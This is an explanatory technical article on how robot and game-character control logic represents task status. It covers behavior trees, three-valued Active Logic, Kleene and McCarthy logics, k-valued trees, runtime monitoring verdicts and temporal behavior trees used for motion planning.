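# Representing failure, uncertainty and time in the control logic of robots and simulated agents

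## Why a task needs more than success and failure

Control logic is the part of a robot's software that decides which task the machine carries out next. It runs as a loop. On each pass, the program reads the sensors (or, for a character in a computer game, the state of the game world), decides what to do, and sends commands to the motors or to other programs. A robot may repeat this loop ten times a second or more. Games can often run it less frequently. *The Behavior Tree Starter Kit*, an introduction for game programmers by Champandard and Dunstan, reports that many games update a character's decisions either every other frame or five times a second.

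Few tasks finish within one pass of the control loop. Driving down a corridor or picking up a box takes seconds or minutes, so the loop starts the task and checks on it during later passes. A task's status is the value it reports to the program that started it. The simplest status is a single true or false, which is enough for much ordinary software but soon causes problems in a control loop.

### A robot waiting for a door

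A delivery robot in an office building might run its control loop ten times a second (10 Hz). When it reaches an automatic door, it sends a request to open it, and the door takes 4 seconds to open. The robot should wait at most 6 seconds before taking a longer route. In this example, the program can check the door only through a function that returns true or false.

On the first pass the door has barely begun to move, so the function returns false. This is accurate, but a program that treats false as failure sends the robot on a needless detour when the door would have opened well within the limit. The programmer could instead make the function return true as soon as the door controller accepts the request. The robot then sets off at once from a metre away, at half a metre per second, and drives into a half-open door 2 seconds later. The function could also wait to return until the door is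 open. Its answer is then correct, but the loop is blocked for 4 seconds, so the program misses 40 passes on which it would have checked for a person stepping in front of the robot, a low battery or a cancelled order.

A partial fix is to call the function again on every pass and treat false as "not yet". When the door works, the function returns false 40 times and then true. But it also returns false when the motor is jammed, so the robot would stand in front of the door for the full 6 seconds even though the door's controller had detected the fault in the first tenth of a second.

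The value "false" covers a door that cannot open, a door whose position nobody can determine, and a door that is not open yet. If the task has failed, the program should stop waiting. It also needs the outcome, the recorded reason why the task ended (often an error code), because a locked door and a jammed one call for different help. If the door's state is undetermined, it makes sense to look again. If the task is merely unfinished, the program should wait until the time limit passes. After that, the task is late, even though the door may be moving exactly as designed.

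Existing interfaces distinguish many of these cases. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework for robot software, has a standard message for automatic doors, *DoorMode*, with five values: closed, moving, open, offline and unknown. None of these can mean "late", because the 6-second limit is specific to this robot. A robot on a less urgent errand might wait 20 seconds, so only the program that made the request can work out that the answer is overdue.

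Lost contact is also neither success nor failure. In ROS 1, *actionlib_msgs/GoalStatus.msg* included a LOST status, which the requesting program could assign to a task but the server doing the work was never supposed to send. The *GoalStatus* message in ROS 2 distinguishes between tasks that are waiting to start, in progress, and being cancelled. Its "unknown" value means only that no program has set the status properly.

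A statement such as "the door is open" is true, false or unknown. It is unknown when data are missing, doubtful or still to come. A task such as "open the door" has succeeded, has failed or is still running. While the door is moving, the statement is false and the task is running. Using one value for both the statement and the task causes the needless detour.

Two Boolean variables, *done* and *failed*, are enough to represent three statuses. Both false means running, *done* alone means success, and *failed* alone means failure. The fourth combination has no meaning, so the programmer has to make sure it never occurs. Industrial controllers work similarly. Under Beckhoff's *General rules for MC function blocks*, which cover software for moving motor axes, a command reports its status through separate Boolean outputs named Busy, Done, Error and CommandAborted, and only one of these may be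 true at a time. The stop command is an exception. Once the axis is at rest, Done becomes true while Busy stays true, because the axis is still locked.

Boolean variables are a sufficient data type for task status, but the program needs enough of them to keep the distinctions that matter. If it has only *done* and *failed*, both are false while a door is moving and also when the door's controller has lost its network connection. A third Boolean would separate the two cases, but only if the programmer thought to add it.

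### How a behavior tree handles the door

Behavior trees build the third status, Running, into the control program. Game developers invented them for non-player characters, and roboticists adopted them later. The standard textbook, *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017), defines a behavior tree as a set of leaves, which act on the world or check it, and inner nodes, which decide which leaf acts next. The root sends a signal called a tick down the tree at a fixed frequency, and every node that receives the tick immediately returns Success, Failure or Running to its parent.

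A leaf is either an action or a condition. An action, such as "open the door", returns Running while it is in progress. A condition, such as "is the door open?", returns Success if it is true and Failure if it is false, but never Running.

A sequence is an inner node that works through its children in order and stops at the first that has not succeeded:

```
function tick_sequence(children):
    for child in children:
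        status = tick(child)
        if status != SUCCESS:
            return status        # FAILURE or RUNNING
    return SUCCESS
```

A fallback, which many programmers call a selector, stops at the first child that has not failed. Swapping SUCCESS and FAILURE in the code above produces one. A decorator has a single child and changes that child's status or limits its run. One common decorator is a timeout, which treats the task as failed if it doesn't finish within a set time.

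With these parts the robot's behavior at the door looks like this:

```
Sequence
    Condition: nobody in the way?
    Fallback (with memory)
        Sequence
            Fallback
                Condition: door open?
                Timeout, 6 seconds
                    Action: open the door
            Action: drive through
        Action: take the longer route
```

On the first tick nobody is in the way, so the tick moves on to "door open?", which returns Failure. The inner fallback then ticks its next child, an action that sends the request to the door controller and returns Running, which passes up to the root. "Drive through" receives no tick, because the sequence above it has stopped at an unfinished child. Neither does "take the longer route", because a fallback moves on only after a failure. The robot stands still, and the whole pass takes a few milliseconds.

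The next 39 ticks repeat this, each starting by checking again for people. On the 41st tick, 4 seconds after the request, "door open?" returns Success and the robot drives. If the motor had jammed, the action would have returned Failure as soon as the controller reported the jam, and the robot would have left for the longer route within a tenth of a second.

All this works only if nodes return quickly. PyTrees' *Terminology*, from the documentation of a Python library for behavior trees, compares a tick to one pass of a control loop and tells programmers to keep it small. Slow work should run elsewhere, while the node only starts it, monitors it and collects the result. *BehaVerify* (2026), on a tool for proving properties of behavior trees, assumes that nodes return instantly and that the world changes only between ticks. If a door takes 4 seconds to open, a tick of a few milliseconds is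 close enough to that assumption, but a node that blocks for the whole 4 seconds violates it.

Some implementations leave out the Running status and let each action continue until it succeeds or fails, which causes the same standstill as in the 40-pass example. Colledanchise and Ögren call these trees non-reactive and judge them to be of limited use, because no other part of the tree can respond to a change while an action runs.

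A state machine, the older and still common alternative, makes waiting a separate state. The robot stays in "waiting for door" until the door opens, the controller reports a fault, or 6 seconds elapse. A state machine needs no Running status, because staying in the state means the same thing. In *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) write one pick-and-place mission as both a state machine and a behavior tree. Colledanchise and Ögren accept that either form can describe any behavior the other can. They argue for trees because they are easier to maintain, since a state machine that can switch from any of its *n* states to any other has *n*(*n* − 1) transitions.

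### What a node remembers

One fallback in the door tree needs its memory. Suppose the door is still moving after 6 seconds. The timeout returns Failure, the crossing fails, and the robot starts on the longer route. Without memory, the fallback would try the door again on the next tick. Because the door would not yet be open, the fallback would start a new request with a new 6-second limit, and the detour would end after a tenth of a second. With memory, the fallback records that the crossing failed and does not retry it until the whole fallback has finished.

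The sequence at the root must instead be stateless, so that its choice on each tick depends only on the world as currently observed, because it has to check for people every time. PyTrees' *Composites* likewise recommends memory for a long series of tasks and no memory for guard conditions that the program should always check first.

The name "sequence" can refer to either kind, even within one library. For BehaviorTree.CPP, a popular C++ library for robots, ROS's *BT::SequenceNode Class Reference* (2019) states that a sequence ticks its earlier children again when a child returns Running. For version 4, *sequence_node.h File Reference* (Faconti, 2025) states that it does not. Under the version 4 rule, the door tree would check for people on the first tick, then wait and drive without checking again. To repeat the check, a version 4 programmer has to use a "ReactiveSequence".

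*Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) compares the names and shows that the textbook and the library also differ on fallbacks. It proposes precise definitions but leaves some questions open. For instance, when the door starts to close in front of a moving robot, a stateless sequence ticks the action that reopens the door before it halts the driving, so both actions briefly run at the same time.

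The difference in meaning may also explain a disagreement about how well trees react. Colledanchise and Ögren count quick reaction among the main strengths of behavior trees. Robohub's *Introduction to behavior trees* (2021) finds state machines better at reacting quickly, and gives the example of a tree that checks the battery only at the start of a sequence. The article also notes that a stateless sequence would repeat the check on every tick.

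### Where late and unknown go

The Running status covers a task that is unfinished, but a task that takes too long has no status of its own. ROS's *BT::TimeoutNode Class Reference* says that the timeout in BehaviorTree.CPP halts a child that has run too long and returns FAILURE, which is also what a jammed motor produces. The shared result does no harm when the robot is choosing between waiting and leaving, but it matters when the robot comes back along the same corridor, because a slow door is worth trying again and a broken one is not. To preserve the difference, the program has to record the outcome outside the status, for example on the blackboard, the memory that the nodes of a tree share.

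A condition can return only Success or Failure, so a missing observation has to become one or the other. In one of Colledanchise and Ögren's examples, a robot looking for a ball doesn't know where it is, so the condition "ball found" returns Failure. This is harmless, since the next node starts a search. With a door, the result depends on how the programmer words the condition. A BehaviorTree.CPP tutorial tree for getting through a door, reproduced in *t05_crossdoor.cpp File Reference* (Faconti, 2025), tests "is the door closed?" and inverts the answer. If the sensor is offline and the condition returns Failure for lack of evidence, the inverter turns this into Success and the robot drives at a door that may be shut. If the tree tested "is the door open?" instead, the same missing reading would lead to a harmless request to open the door.

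Even with a working sensor, knowing that a door is not closed doesn't establish that it is open. In MTConnect, a data standard for machine tools, *DoorStateEnum* has a third value, UNLATCHED, for a door in an intermediate position that is not confirmed as either closed or open.

*Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees* (2020) lets a condition return "unknown" as a third value. The planning method adds an action that changes the world if a condition is false, and an action to observe the condition if it is unknown. The robot at the door would request opening if it knew the door was closed, and turn its camera if it didn't know whether the door was open.

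Champandard and Dunstan would resist adding more statuses. They treat all conditions as effectively Boolean and advise against even a separate ERROR status for unforeseen problems, arguing that it complicates the rest of the tree without making it more powerful. Every inner node would need a rule for each new status, and many conditions really are true or false, such as whether a game character has any ammunition left, since the game stores the exact count. A robot's programmer can also follow their advice by adding a second Boolean condition, "is the door reading less than half a second old?", before the one that uses the reading. However, the programmer has to remember to add such a check before every condition that depends on a sensor.

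## Active Logic, a three-valued logic for game characters

Behavior trees became well known through *Halo 2*, a 2004 shooting game whose computer-controlled characters chose among about 50 behaviors, such as fighting, searching and getting into a vehicle. Isla explained in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (2005) that most of these choices used a prioritized list. The program went down the list and ran the first behavior that could run, and a behavior higher up could interrupt it on a later tick. A single yes-or-no test determined whether each candidate was relevant at that moment.

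*Implementing Behavior Trees using Three-Valued Logic* (2020), by the game developer Thibaud de Souza, proposes building behavior trees out of ordinary program code. Studios usually build them in a visual editor or a small special-purpose language, but de Souza objects that these work poorly with the testing and search tools programmers already use. His article for game programmers, *Behavior trees and the future of intelligent control 2* (2020), gives the example of a beginner's sniper function that loads the gun, aims and shoots on three successive lines. Ordinary code runs all three lines in the same instant, although loading a gun takes seconds.

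In a changing world, any step may fail or have to wait, so De Souza has each function return −1 for failing, 0 for running or 1 for complete. These values correspond to Failure, Running and Success in other behavior trees. His C# library, Active Logic, adds operators for calculating with them.

### The operators

A sequence of two tasks is `x && y`, the C# sign for "and", and a fallback is `x || y`, the sign for "or". As in other behavior trees, the program calls y only if x is complete in a sequence or failing in a fallback. Otherwise the result is the status of x. Without its time limit and its check for people, the delivery robot's door crossing fits into one expression:

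```
status CrossDoor() =>
    (DoorIsOpen() || OpenDoor()) && DriveThrough()
    || TakeLongerRoute();
```

`DoorIsOpen` can be an ordinary Boolean function, because the library converts true to complete and false to failing. While the door moves, the whole expression is running, and the program calls neither `DriveThrough` nor `TakeLongerRoute`.

This depends on an unusual feature of C# that lets programmers define what `&&` does with their own types, while the language still skips the second part when the first has settled the result. The type has to supply two tests, one for values that stop an "and" and one for values that stop an "or", and a running status has to pass both.

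In C++, by contrast, a redefined `&&` calls both functions before combining their results, so the robot would start driving while the door was still opening. De Souza notes that C++, Rust and Python lack the C# feature, but he lists C++ and Rust in his conclusion among the languages that suit the approach. The later article gives a second notation that can be used in C++ and Python, but it works only for trees that store which steps have finished.

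Two more operators run both tasks at the same time. The strict operator, `x * y`, is for tasks that must both complete, and it returns the smaller of the two numbers. The lenient operator, `x + y`, is for tasks that serve the same purpose, and it returns the larger. Suppose a guard is shouting for help (0) and has pulled an alarm cord that turned out to be broken (−1). The strict operator returns −1, while the lenient one returns 0 because the shouting may still bring someone.

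| First task | Second task | Sequence | Strict | Fallback | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| failing | failing | failing | failing | failing | failing |
| failing | running | failing | failing | running | running |
| failing | complete | failing | failing | complete | complete |
| running | failing | **running** | **failing** | running | running |
| running | running | running | running | running | running |
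| running | complete | running | running | **running** | **complete** |
| complete | failing | failing | failing | complete | complete |
| complete | running | running | running | complete | complete |
| complete | complete | complete | complete | complete | complete |

Four operators change the status of a single task, as decorators do in other behavior trees:

| Status of the task | Negate (!) | Promote (+) | Demote (−) | Condone (~) |
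|---|---|---|---|---|
| failing | complete | running | failing | complete |
| running | running | complete | failing | running |
| complete | failing | complete | running | complete |

Condoning suits an optional step, such as closing a door after going through it, where the character should move on whether or not the step succeeds. Demoting a completed task makes it count as running, which can keep a guard at a post after the guard arrives.

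### Left to right, or all at once

The sequence and the strict operator differ in one row of the first table, as do the fallback and the lenient operator. Two older logics also differ in those two rows.

In the three-valued logic of the mathematician Stephen Kleene, the third value stands for a truth value not yet determined, and the order of the parts doesn't matter. An "and" is false if either part is false, and an "or" is true if either part is true. SQL, the standard language for database queries, uses this logic, as *A Denotational Engineering of Programming Languages* (2019) points out. A search for customers who live in Norway or owe money will therefore find a debtor whose country is missing from the record. De Souza's strict and lenient operators have Kleene's truth tables, but his sequence and fallback operators don't, because they ignore the second part if the first is running.

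De Souza's sequence and Kleene's "and" give different results for "running and failing". For example, a character might have to cross a room and then open a chest. While it is still walking, the chest is out of reach, so `OpenChest` would return failing. De Souza's sequence returns running, so the character keeps walking. Kleene's "and" returns false, so the character would give up at the first step, since the chest is always out of reach at the start. Kleene's result would be better if the chest needed a key that the character didn't have, because the walk would then be pointless. A programmer can get the same benefit from a sequence by checking for the key first.

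A more basic problem is that Kleene's logic may require the status of both parts, and calling one of these functions starts the task. A robot that called `DriveThrough` just to learn its status would set off towards a half-open door. A monitor that only evaluates a recorded trajectory starts no tasks, so it can use Kleene's rules safely.

For "running or complete", suppose a character that needs light is lighting a torch when the sun comes up. With `LightTorch() || IsDaylight()`, de Souza's fallback is running, so the character goes on lighting the torch. Kleene's "or" is true, so the character would stop. Kleene's result is more sensible here, though swapping the two parts gives "complete" in both logics. In a left-to-right logic, the programmer has to put the quick check before the slow action.

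De Souza's two tables are older than his paper. *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I* (1960), in which John McCarthy introduced the programming language Lisp, defines "p and q" as "if p then q, otherwise false", and "p or q" as "if p then true, otherwise q". If computing p never ends, the machine never reaches q, and the whole expression is undefined. McCarthy pointed out that "p and q" can therefore differ from "q and p", and considered this desirable because the machine doesn't have to compute q when p is false.

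*A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* (Aldini, Mezzina and colleagues, 2026) shows McCarthy's table for "or" next to Kleene's. Swapping true and false throughout McCarthy's table gives his table for "and". If we read "undefined" as running, both of McCarthy's tables match de Souza's in every entry. De Souza compares his operators with Kleene's and does not cite McCarthy.

The third value still behaves differently in practice. McCarthy's undefined expression may be a computation that never returns, which leaves the program stuck. In Active Logic, a running status arrives within a fraction of a second, and the next tick may replace it with complete or failing.

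Some papers use formulas that ignore order to define nodes that run their children in order. *LLM-HBT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to extend the behavior trees of robot teams, states that a sequence fails on its first failing child. But its formula gives Failure if any child fails and Running if any child is running, so both apply when a running child comes before a failing one. *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) gives Failure precedence in such cases, as Kleene would. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022) gives Running precedence, which is wrong when a failing child comes before a running one.

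These formulas cause no problems if they cover only the children that received a tick. A sequence stops at the first child that has not succeeded, so at most one of those children can be running or failing. But a verification tool that computed a value for every child would check a different tree from the one the robot runs.

### Making coffee with and without memory

The operators `&&` and `||` are stateless, and de Souza defends this choice with the example of making coffee. His first version is a stateful sequence, which records completed steps. The agent fills the kettle, switches it on, puts ground coffee in the pot, waits for the kettle to switch itself off, pours the water into the pot, waits a minute or two and fills a cup. This works if the kitchen starts empty and nobody interferes. If someone takes the hot water while the agent is measuring the coffee, the sequence still records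 the kettle as filled, and the agent goes on to pour from an empty kettle.

Without memory, this sequence can loop forever. On each tick, it starts from the beginning and checks whether the kettle is full and switched on. When the water boils, the kettle switches itself off. The next tick switches it on again, so the water keeps boiling and the coffee is never made.

De Souza therefore rewrites the task as a stateless fallback, which starts from the goal and works backwards:

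1. Coffee ready: pour it into the cup.
2. Coffee infusing: wait.
3. Kettle off and water hot: pour the water into the pot.
4. Add ground coffee to the pot.
5. Cold water in the kettle: switch the kettle on.
6. Fill the kettle.

In an empty kitchen the first three steps fail, so the agent begins with the ground coffee. Step 4 has to fail once there is coffee in the pot, or the steps below it would never run. The agent then fills the kettle and switches it on, and on later ticks it works back up the list until the cup is full. If somebody empties the kettle halfway through, the agent refills it. If a colleague has already made coffee, the agent pours a cup on the first tick. If the kettle is hot but the pot is empty, the agent pours in the water before adding the coffee, which does no harm.

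*A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) partly explains this with the rule that success conditions in a stateless tree must be in the present tense. The robot can check "the robot is holding the object" at any time, but it needs a memory to check "the robot has grasped the object". For the kettle, "the water is hot" is a better condition than "the kettle is on", and it would stop the repeated boiling. The stateless sequence would still fail, because pouring the water out leaves the kettle empty and the next tick would send the agent back to fill it. Reversing the order solves this, because the fallback checks the steps nearest the goal first.

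One weakness of stateless control is dithering, Isla's term for rapid switching between two or more actions. Biggar and colleagues describe a robot that recharges whenever its battery is below 10%. It drives to the charger at 9.9%, reaches 10.1% moments later, goes back to work and soon has to return. One fix is a variable that stays true from the start of charging until the battery is full. Biggar and colleagues object that this hides the reason for the robot's behavior, since an observer who sees a half-charged robot can't predict what it will do next. They prefer a small state machine above the tree, with one state for charging and one for everything else. The state machine also stores what the robot was doing, but its diagram shows the rules for entering and leaving the charging state.

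Sometimes an agent needs memory, however its conditions are worded. Biggar and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that has to follow a wall but can see only the 25 squares around it. After it passes through a gap, its view is identical to the one it had before. A stateless agent must make the same choice in both places, so it goes back and forth through the gap forever.

De Souza accepts several uses for remembered state, although he headed part of his article "Stateful control is evil". A character performing a dance or a ritual has to remember its place, because the steps leave no trace in the world that a later tick could check. A weapon may need a pause between shots. In a simple shooting game, the program fully controls the order of menu, play and score, so nothing can interfere with the sequence. *Halo 2* also needed some memory, for instance to stop a character from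 throwing a second grenade too soon, and its programmers stored this outside the tree.

De Souza estimates that he spent 80% of his development time on stateful features, and he recommends them for perhaps 15% of uses. He reports, as a rule of thumb, that programmers catch stateless bugs in functional testing, while stateful ones go unnoticed until quality control or even release. This is plausible because a stateful bug may appear only after a particular series of events, but he gives no counts.

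### What three numbers leave out

Active Logic uses the value 0 (running) for both work in progress and uncertainty. De Souza justifies this by saying that in a program acting over time, uncertainty "arises and resolves in time". That is true of a kettle coming to the boil, but not of a guard who can't see into a dark room. If `RoomIsEmpty` returned running for lack of light, the sequence `RoomIsEmpty() && Enter()` would leave the guard in the doorway forever, because nothing in it makes the guard switch on a lamp.

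*Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees* uses "running" for both unfinished tasks and conditions whose value is unknown. A planner that inspects the condition directly can still distinguish the two, because an ordinary condition never takes time to run. Once the value has passed up to a parent node, an unknown condition looks the same as an unfinished task.

As in other behavior trees, the status also contains no deadline and no reason for failure. The library has timers, such as a two-second delay before the score appears, but these are separate from the status. When a task fails, the library can log a programmer's message, such as "No target", for debugging. The parent node still receives only the number. The status also has no value for an outcome such as "skipped", which PLEXIL, a NASA language for plans, distinguishes from failure.

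De Souza claims that programs written this way are shorter, easier to read and less prone to errors. The paper supports this with a short sample program, in which a hunter-gatherer looks for food by day and sleeps at night. The claim about errors would need a comparison, which de Souza did not publish. For example, two groups of programmers could build the same characters, one with Active Logic and the other with a conventional library.

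### Trees with more return values

Biggar and colleagues extend behavior trees to any fixed number *k* of return values. A *k*-BT has *k* kinds of inner node, one for each value. The node for value *i* ticks its children from left to right as long as they return *i*. If a child returns anything else, the node stops and returns that value. If every child returns *i*, the node returns *i*.

With two values, success and failure, this produces ordinary behavior trees. The node for success is the sequence, which moves on while its children succeed, and the node for failure is the fallback. Any value outside the *k* values has no node of its own and counts as running, so the action that returned it continues.

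A third value could be "unknown". A node that handles it might have two children, one that reads the door sensor and one that checks the door with a camera. If the sensor gives a clear answer, the node returns it immediately. If the sensor is offline, the node tries the camera. This distinguishes missing information from unfinished work, which Active Logic cannot do.

Extra values can also represent reasons for failure, like error codes. "Locked" could lead an agent to request a key, and "jammed" could lead it to call for repairs. Biggar and colleagues also suggest degrees of success, such as when a robot has moved only some of the objects to where they belong.

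Champandard and Dunstan opposed additional statuses because they complicate the rest of the tree. The *k*-BT avoids some of this complication, since one rule covers every kind of node and every value. But once "locked" and "jammed" are separate values, no single node catches both. If the robot should take the longer route in either case, the programmer has to nest one node inside another and write out the longer route under each.

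Unhandled values are riskier. Biggar and colleagues treat them as "running" so that the same action can work in trees that handle different values. But if an action that opens a door returns "jammed" in a tree without a node for that value, the robot keeps trying to open the door. In most programming languages, an unhandled error stops the program, which makes the failure easier to notice.

Some decision diagrams also cannot be turned into behavior trees, even with more return values. In *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (2022), the same three researchers study loop-free diagrams in which arrows labelled with return values lead from one action to the next. They prove that such a diagram is equivalent to a *k*-BT only if it breaks down completely into simple chains, each of which can stand in for a single action. They also give a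 small diagram that has no equivalent behavior tree, however its arrows are labelled.

Adding a value for "late" would not be enough to represent a deadline either. In a stateless tree, an action's return value can depend only on what the agent currently observes. A door that has been moving for 5 seconds can look just like one that has been moving for 7, so the action can return "late" only if some other part of the program tracks the time.

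## Temporal behavior trees with an unknown truth value

A program can check a statement that includes a deadline, such as "the door opens within 6 seconds." Unlike "the door is open," this statement is about a stretch of time rather than a single moment. Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about stretches of time.

Roboticists often use signal temporal logic (STL), which describes measured quantities such as position, speed or battery charge. Its basic statements compare a number computed from the measurements with zero. "The robot is at least half a metre from the wall" becomes "the distance minus 0.5 is zero or more". Statements can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", and STL's main operators for time are these:

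- ◇[a,b] P ("eventually") is true if P is true at one or more of the steps from a to b.
- □[a,b] P ("always") is true if P is true at every step from a to b.

At ten steps a second, the delivery robot's 6-second limit becomes ◇[0,60] "the door is open". Programmers can also nest the operators. For example, the formula ◇[0,10] □[0,2] (y ≥ 5) requires y to be at least 5 at some step up to step 10 and to stay at or above 5 for the next two steps, so the last measurement that can matter comes at step 12.

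### Verdicts before the time is up

Suppose a robot has to reach area A within 10 steps and avoid obstacles throughout those steps. The table gives the verdicts in four situations.

| Latest step | What has happened so far | Reach A within 10 steps | Stay clear for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A not reached, no collision | unknown | unknown |
| 7 | A reached, no collision | true | unknown |
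| 8 | A reached at step 7, collision at step 8 | true | false |
| 10 | A never reached, no collision | false | true |

An "eventually" formula can become true before its time window ends but becomes false only when the window ends, while an "always" formula becomes false at the first violation and true only when the window ends.

These verdicts come from runtime monitoring, in which a program called a monitor watches another program run and checks the run against a formal statement. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) defined three verdicts for linear temporal logic (LTL), an older logic whose "always" and "eventually" have no time limits. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the run would satisfy the statement, false if none would, and inconclusive otherwise.

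Their main example is a C++ program that must not start any parallel threads before it has finished initializing. The verdict is false if a thread starts too early and true if initialization finishes first. Either verdict is final, so the monitor can stop. Until one of the two events happens, the verdict is inconclusive. With only two values, a tester couldn't tell a program that has initialized safely from one that might still start a thread too early.

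The verdict on some statements, such as "every request is eventually acknowledged", stays inconclusive forever, because a pending request may still be acknowledged and another request may always follow. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore split the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The example statement is presumably false while a request is pending.

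A time limit helps more. "Every request is acknowledged within 10 seconds" becomes false as soon as one request has waited longer than that, although no finite observation can make it true. But a time limit doesn't always lead to a verdict. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) gives a timed formula for which a monitor never reaches a verdict on infinitely many runs, some of which satisfy the formula and some of which violate it.

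Considering every possible continuation takes a lot of computation. Evaluating each part of a statement separately and combining the values takes less, but *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes that this method can't recognize statements that are true whatever happens. For example, "The robot reaches A within 10 steps, or it doesn't" is true from the start by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's definition. But if the robot hasn't reached A by step 4, both halves are unknown, and in Kleene's logic "unknown or unknown" is unknown.

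### Behavior trees for checking recordings

*Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Singh and colleagues, 2024) puts STL formulas in the leaves of behavior trees. Such a tree describes what a correct run looks like rather than controlling a robot, and a program compares a recording with that description.

For a sequence, the program tries to cut the recording into consecutive pieces that each satisfy the corresponding child. A fallback needs only one child that the recording satisfies from some point onwards. A timeout requires the recording to satisfy its child within the first *t* steps. Other nodes represent parallel and repeated tasks.

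The program also computes a robustness score, which is negative if the recording violates the tree and otherwise zero or positive. The score's size measures how far the recording is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the tree. Because the program scores each piece separately, it can show which part of a task went wrong. Schirmer and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which 13 people each flew a simulated drone 25 times past six waypoints to an end point. The second stage, next to an obstacle, was the hardest, and the pilots consistently failed the last stage.

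This method has only two verdicts because it was designed for finished recordings. An "eventually" is false if the event hasn't happened by the end of the recording. Applying this rule to a robot that is still driving would produce the same premature "false" that sent the delivery robot on a needless detour.

### Adding the third value

In *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis*, Matheu, Baras and Belta add the truth value "unknown" to these trees and use them to plan a robot's movements. Given a tree and a mathematical model of the robot, their program searches for the sequence of accelerations that satisfies the tree with the least effort.

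A statement can be unknown in the logic for two reasons. One is that a measurement is close to a boundary. The user chooses a threshold δ, and a basic statement about a number *f* is true if *f* ≥ δ, false if *f* ≤ −δ, and unknown in between. If δ is 25 centimetres, the statement "the robot is in A" is true for a robot 30 centimetres inside the edge of A, false for one 30 centimetres outside it, and unknown for one 10 centimetres inside it.

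The other source is time that has not yet elapsed. Matheu, Baras and Belta use the same numbers as Active Logic, with −1 for false, 0 for unknown and 1 for true, and Kleene's "and" (the smallest value) and "or" (the largest). If z is the value of P at each step, the rules for time are:

```
eventually P, time over:     max(z_a, ..., z_b)
eventually P, time not over: max(0, z_a, ..., z_now)
always P, time over:         min(z_a, ..., z_b)
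always P, time not over:     min(0, z_a, ..., z_now)
```

The extra 0 keeps an "eventually" from becoming false too early and an "always" from becoming true too early. For "reach A within 10 steps", if a robot has been outside A from step 0 to step 4, the result is max(0, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1) = 0, or unknown. If it is still outside at step 10, the formula no longer includes the 0 and the result is −1.

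Both uses of "unknown" existed before. *Towards Proved Formal Specification and Verification of STL Operators as Synchronous Observers* (2023) uses Kleene's logic for STL statements whose time isn't up, and *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) uses it for uncertainty about a system's state. Matheu, Baras and Belta apply both to the nodes of a behavior tree. For two subtasks P and Q, the value over the steps from s to e is:

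```
Sequence(P, Q) = max over all cuts c of  min(P from s to c, Q from c+1 to e)
Selector(P, Q) = max over all cuts c of  max(P from s to c, Q from c+1 to e)
```

Suppose a plan runs from step 0 to step 5, P is "eventually reach A", Q is "eventually reach B", and both time limits extend beyond step 5. If the robot is in A at step 2 and in B at step 5, a cut after step 2 makes both parts true, so the sequence is true. If the robot visits B at step 1 and A at step 3, no cut makes both parts true, and the sequence is unknown because the robot could still return to B.

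To find a plan, the program turns all these rules into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each basic statement needs three 0-or-1 variables per step, one for each truth value, and exactly one of them must be 1. Four inequalities link these variables to the robot's position. A final constraint requires the whole tree to have the value 1.

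### Two planning experiments

In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to reach A and then B while avoiding two obstacles. If its battery was below 80%, it had to visit a charger between the two. The plan covered 25 steps of 0.5 seconds. The optimization problem had 4,800 integer variables and 4,775 linear constraints, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the best plan in 97.28 seconds on a 16-core desktop computer. The robot went straight from A to B with a full battery and stopped at the charger with a low one.

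In the second experiment, each of three robots had to reach its own goal and then another, while avoiding the obstacles and keeping a minimum distance from the other robots. The solver took 307.75 seconds for 20 steps of 0.5 seconds each. The robots lined up to pass through the gap between the obstacles, although the tree contained no instruction to queue.

The first plan took almost eight times as long to compute as the 12.5 seconds of motion it covered, and the second took about 31 times as long as its 10 seconds. At that speed, the program could plan a route in advance, but it couldn't replan in time if a person stepped in front of the robot. The model doesn't include disturbances, so the plans are guaranteed to satisfy the tree only if the robot moves exactly as the model predicts.

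The experiments also barely test the tree's ability to recover from failure. The battery variable represents the charge at the start, so the choice between the two routes is fixed before the robot moves. No subtask fails on the way and forces the robot to try something else.

The problem grows quickly as sequences get longer, because the program has to consider every way of dividing the time among the subtasks. With 25 possible places to cut, there are 25 ways to divide the time between two subtasks, 300 for three, 2,300 for four and 12,650 for five. Matheu, Baras and Belta calculate that for a plan of *N* steps and a sequence of *k* subtasks, the number of constraints grows like *N*^(*k*+1). In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. The size of a problem doesn't reliably predict its solving time, however, since the three-robot problem had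 fewer than half as many integer variables as the other and took three times as long.

Part of this growth seems avoidable. Matheu, Baras and Belta prove that a sequence of three subtasks is equivalent to a sequence of two in which the second is itself a sequence. A program could therefore compute the value of the inner sequence once for each pair of start and end steps and reuse it. Each additional subtask would then add a number of constraints proportional to *N*³, instead of multiplying the total by *N* as in the published formula. Schirmer and colleagues compute their robustness scores this way.

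### What the third value adds

The third value adds very little to planning. The solver accepts a plan only if the whole tree is true, so it rejects both "unknown" and "false". The maximum or minimum of several values is 1 (true) only if at least one of them is 1. Merging "unknown" and "false" into "not true" would therefore leave the same set of acceptable plans in these experiments, as long as the safety margin δ stayed in place.

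The larger choice of plans comes from the movable cut, which also works with two truth values, although Matheu, Baras and Belta attribute it to the ternary logic. They compare their sequence with an STL formula that fixes in advance the step by which the robot must finish the first subtask, but STL can also leave that step open with a nested formula such as "eventually be in A and, from then on, eventually be in B".

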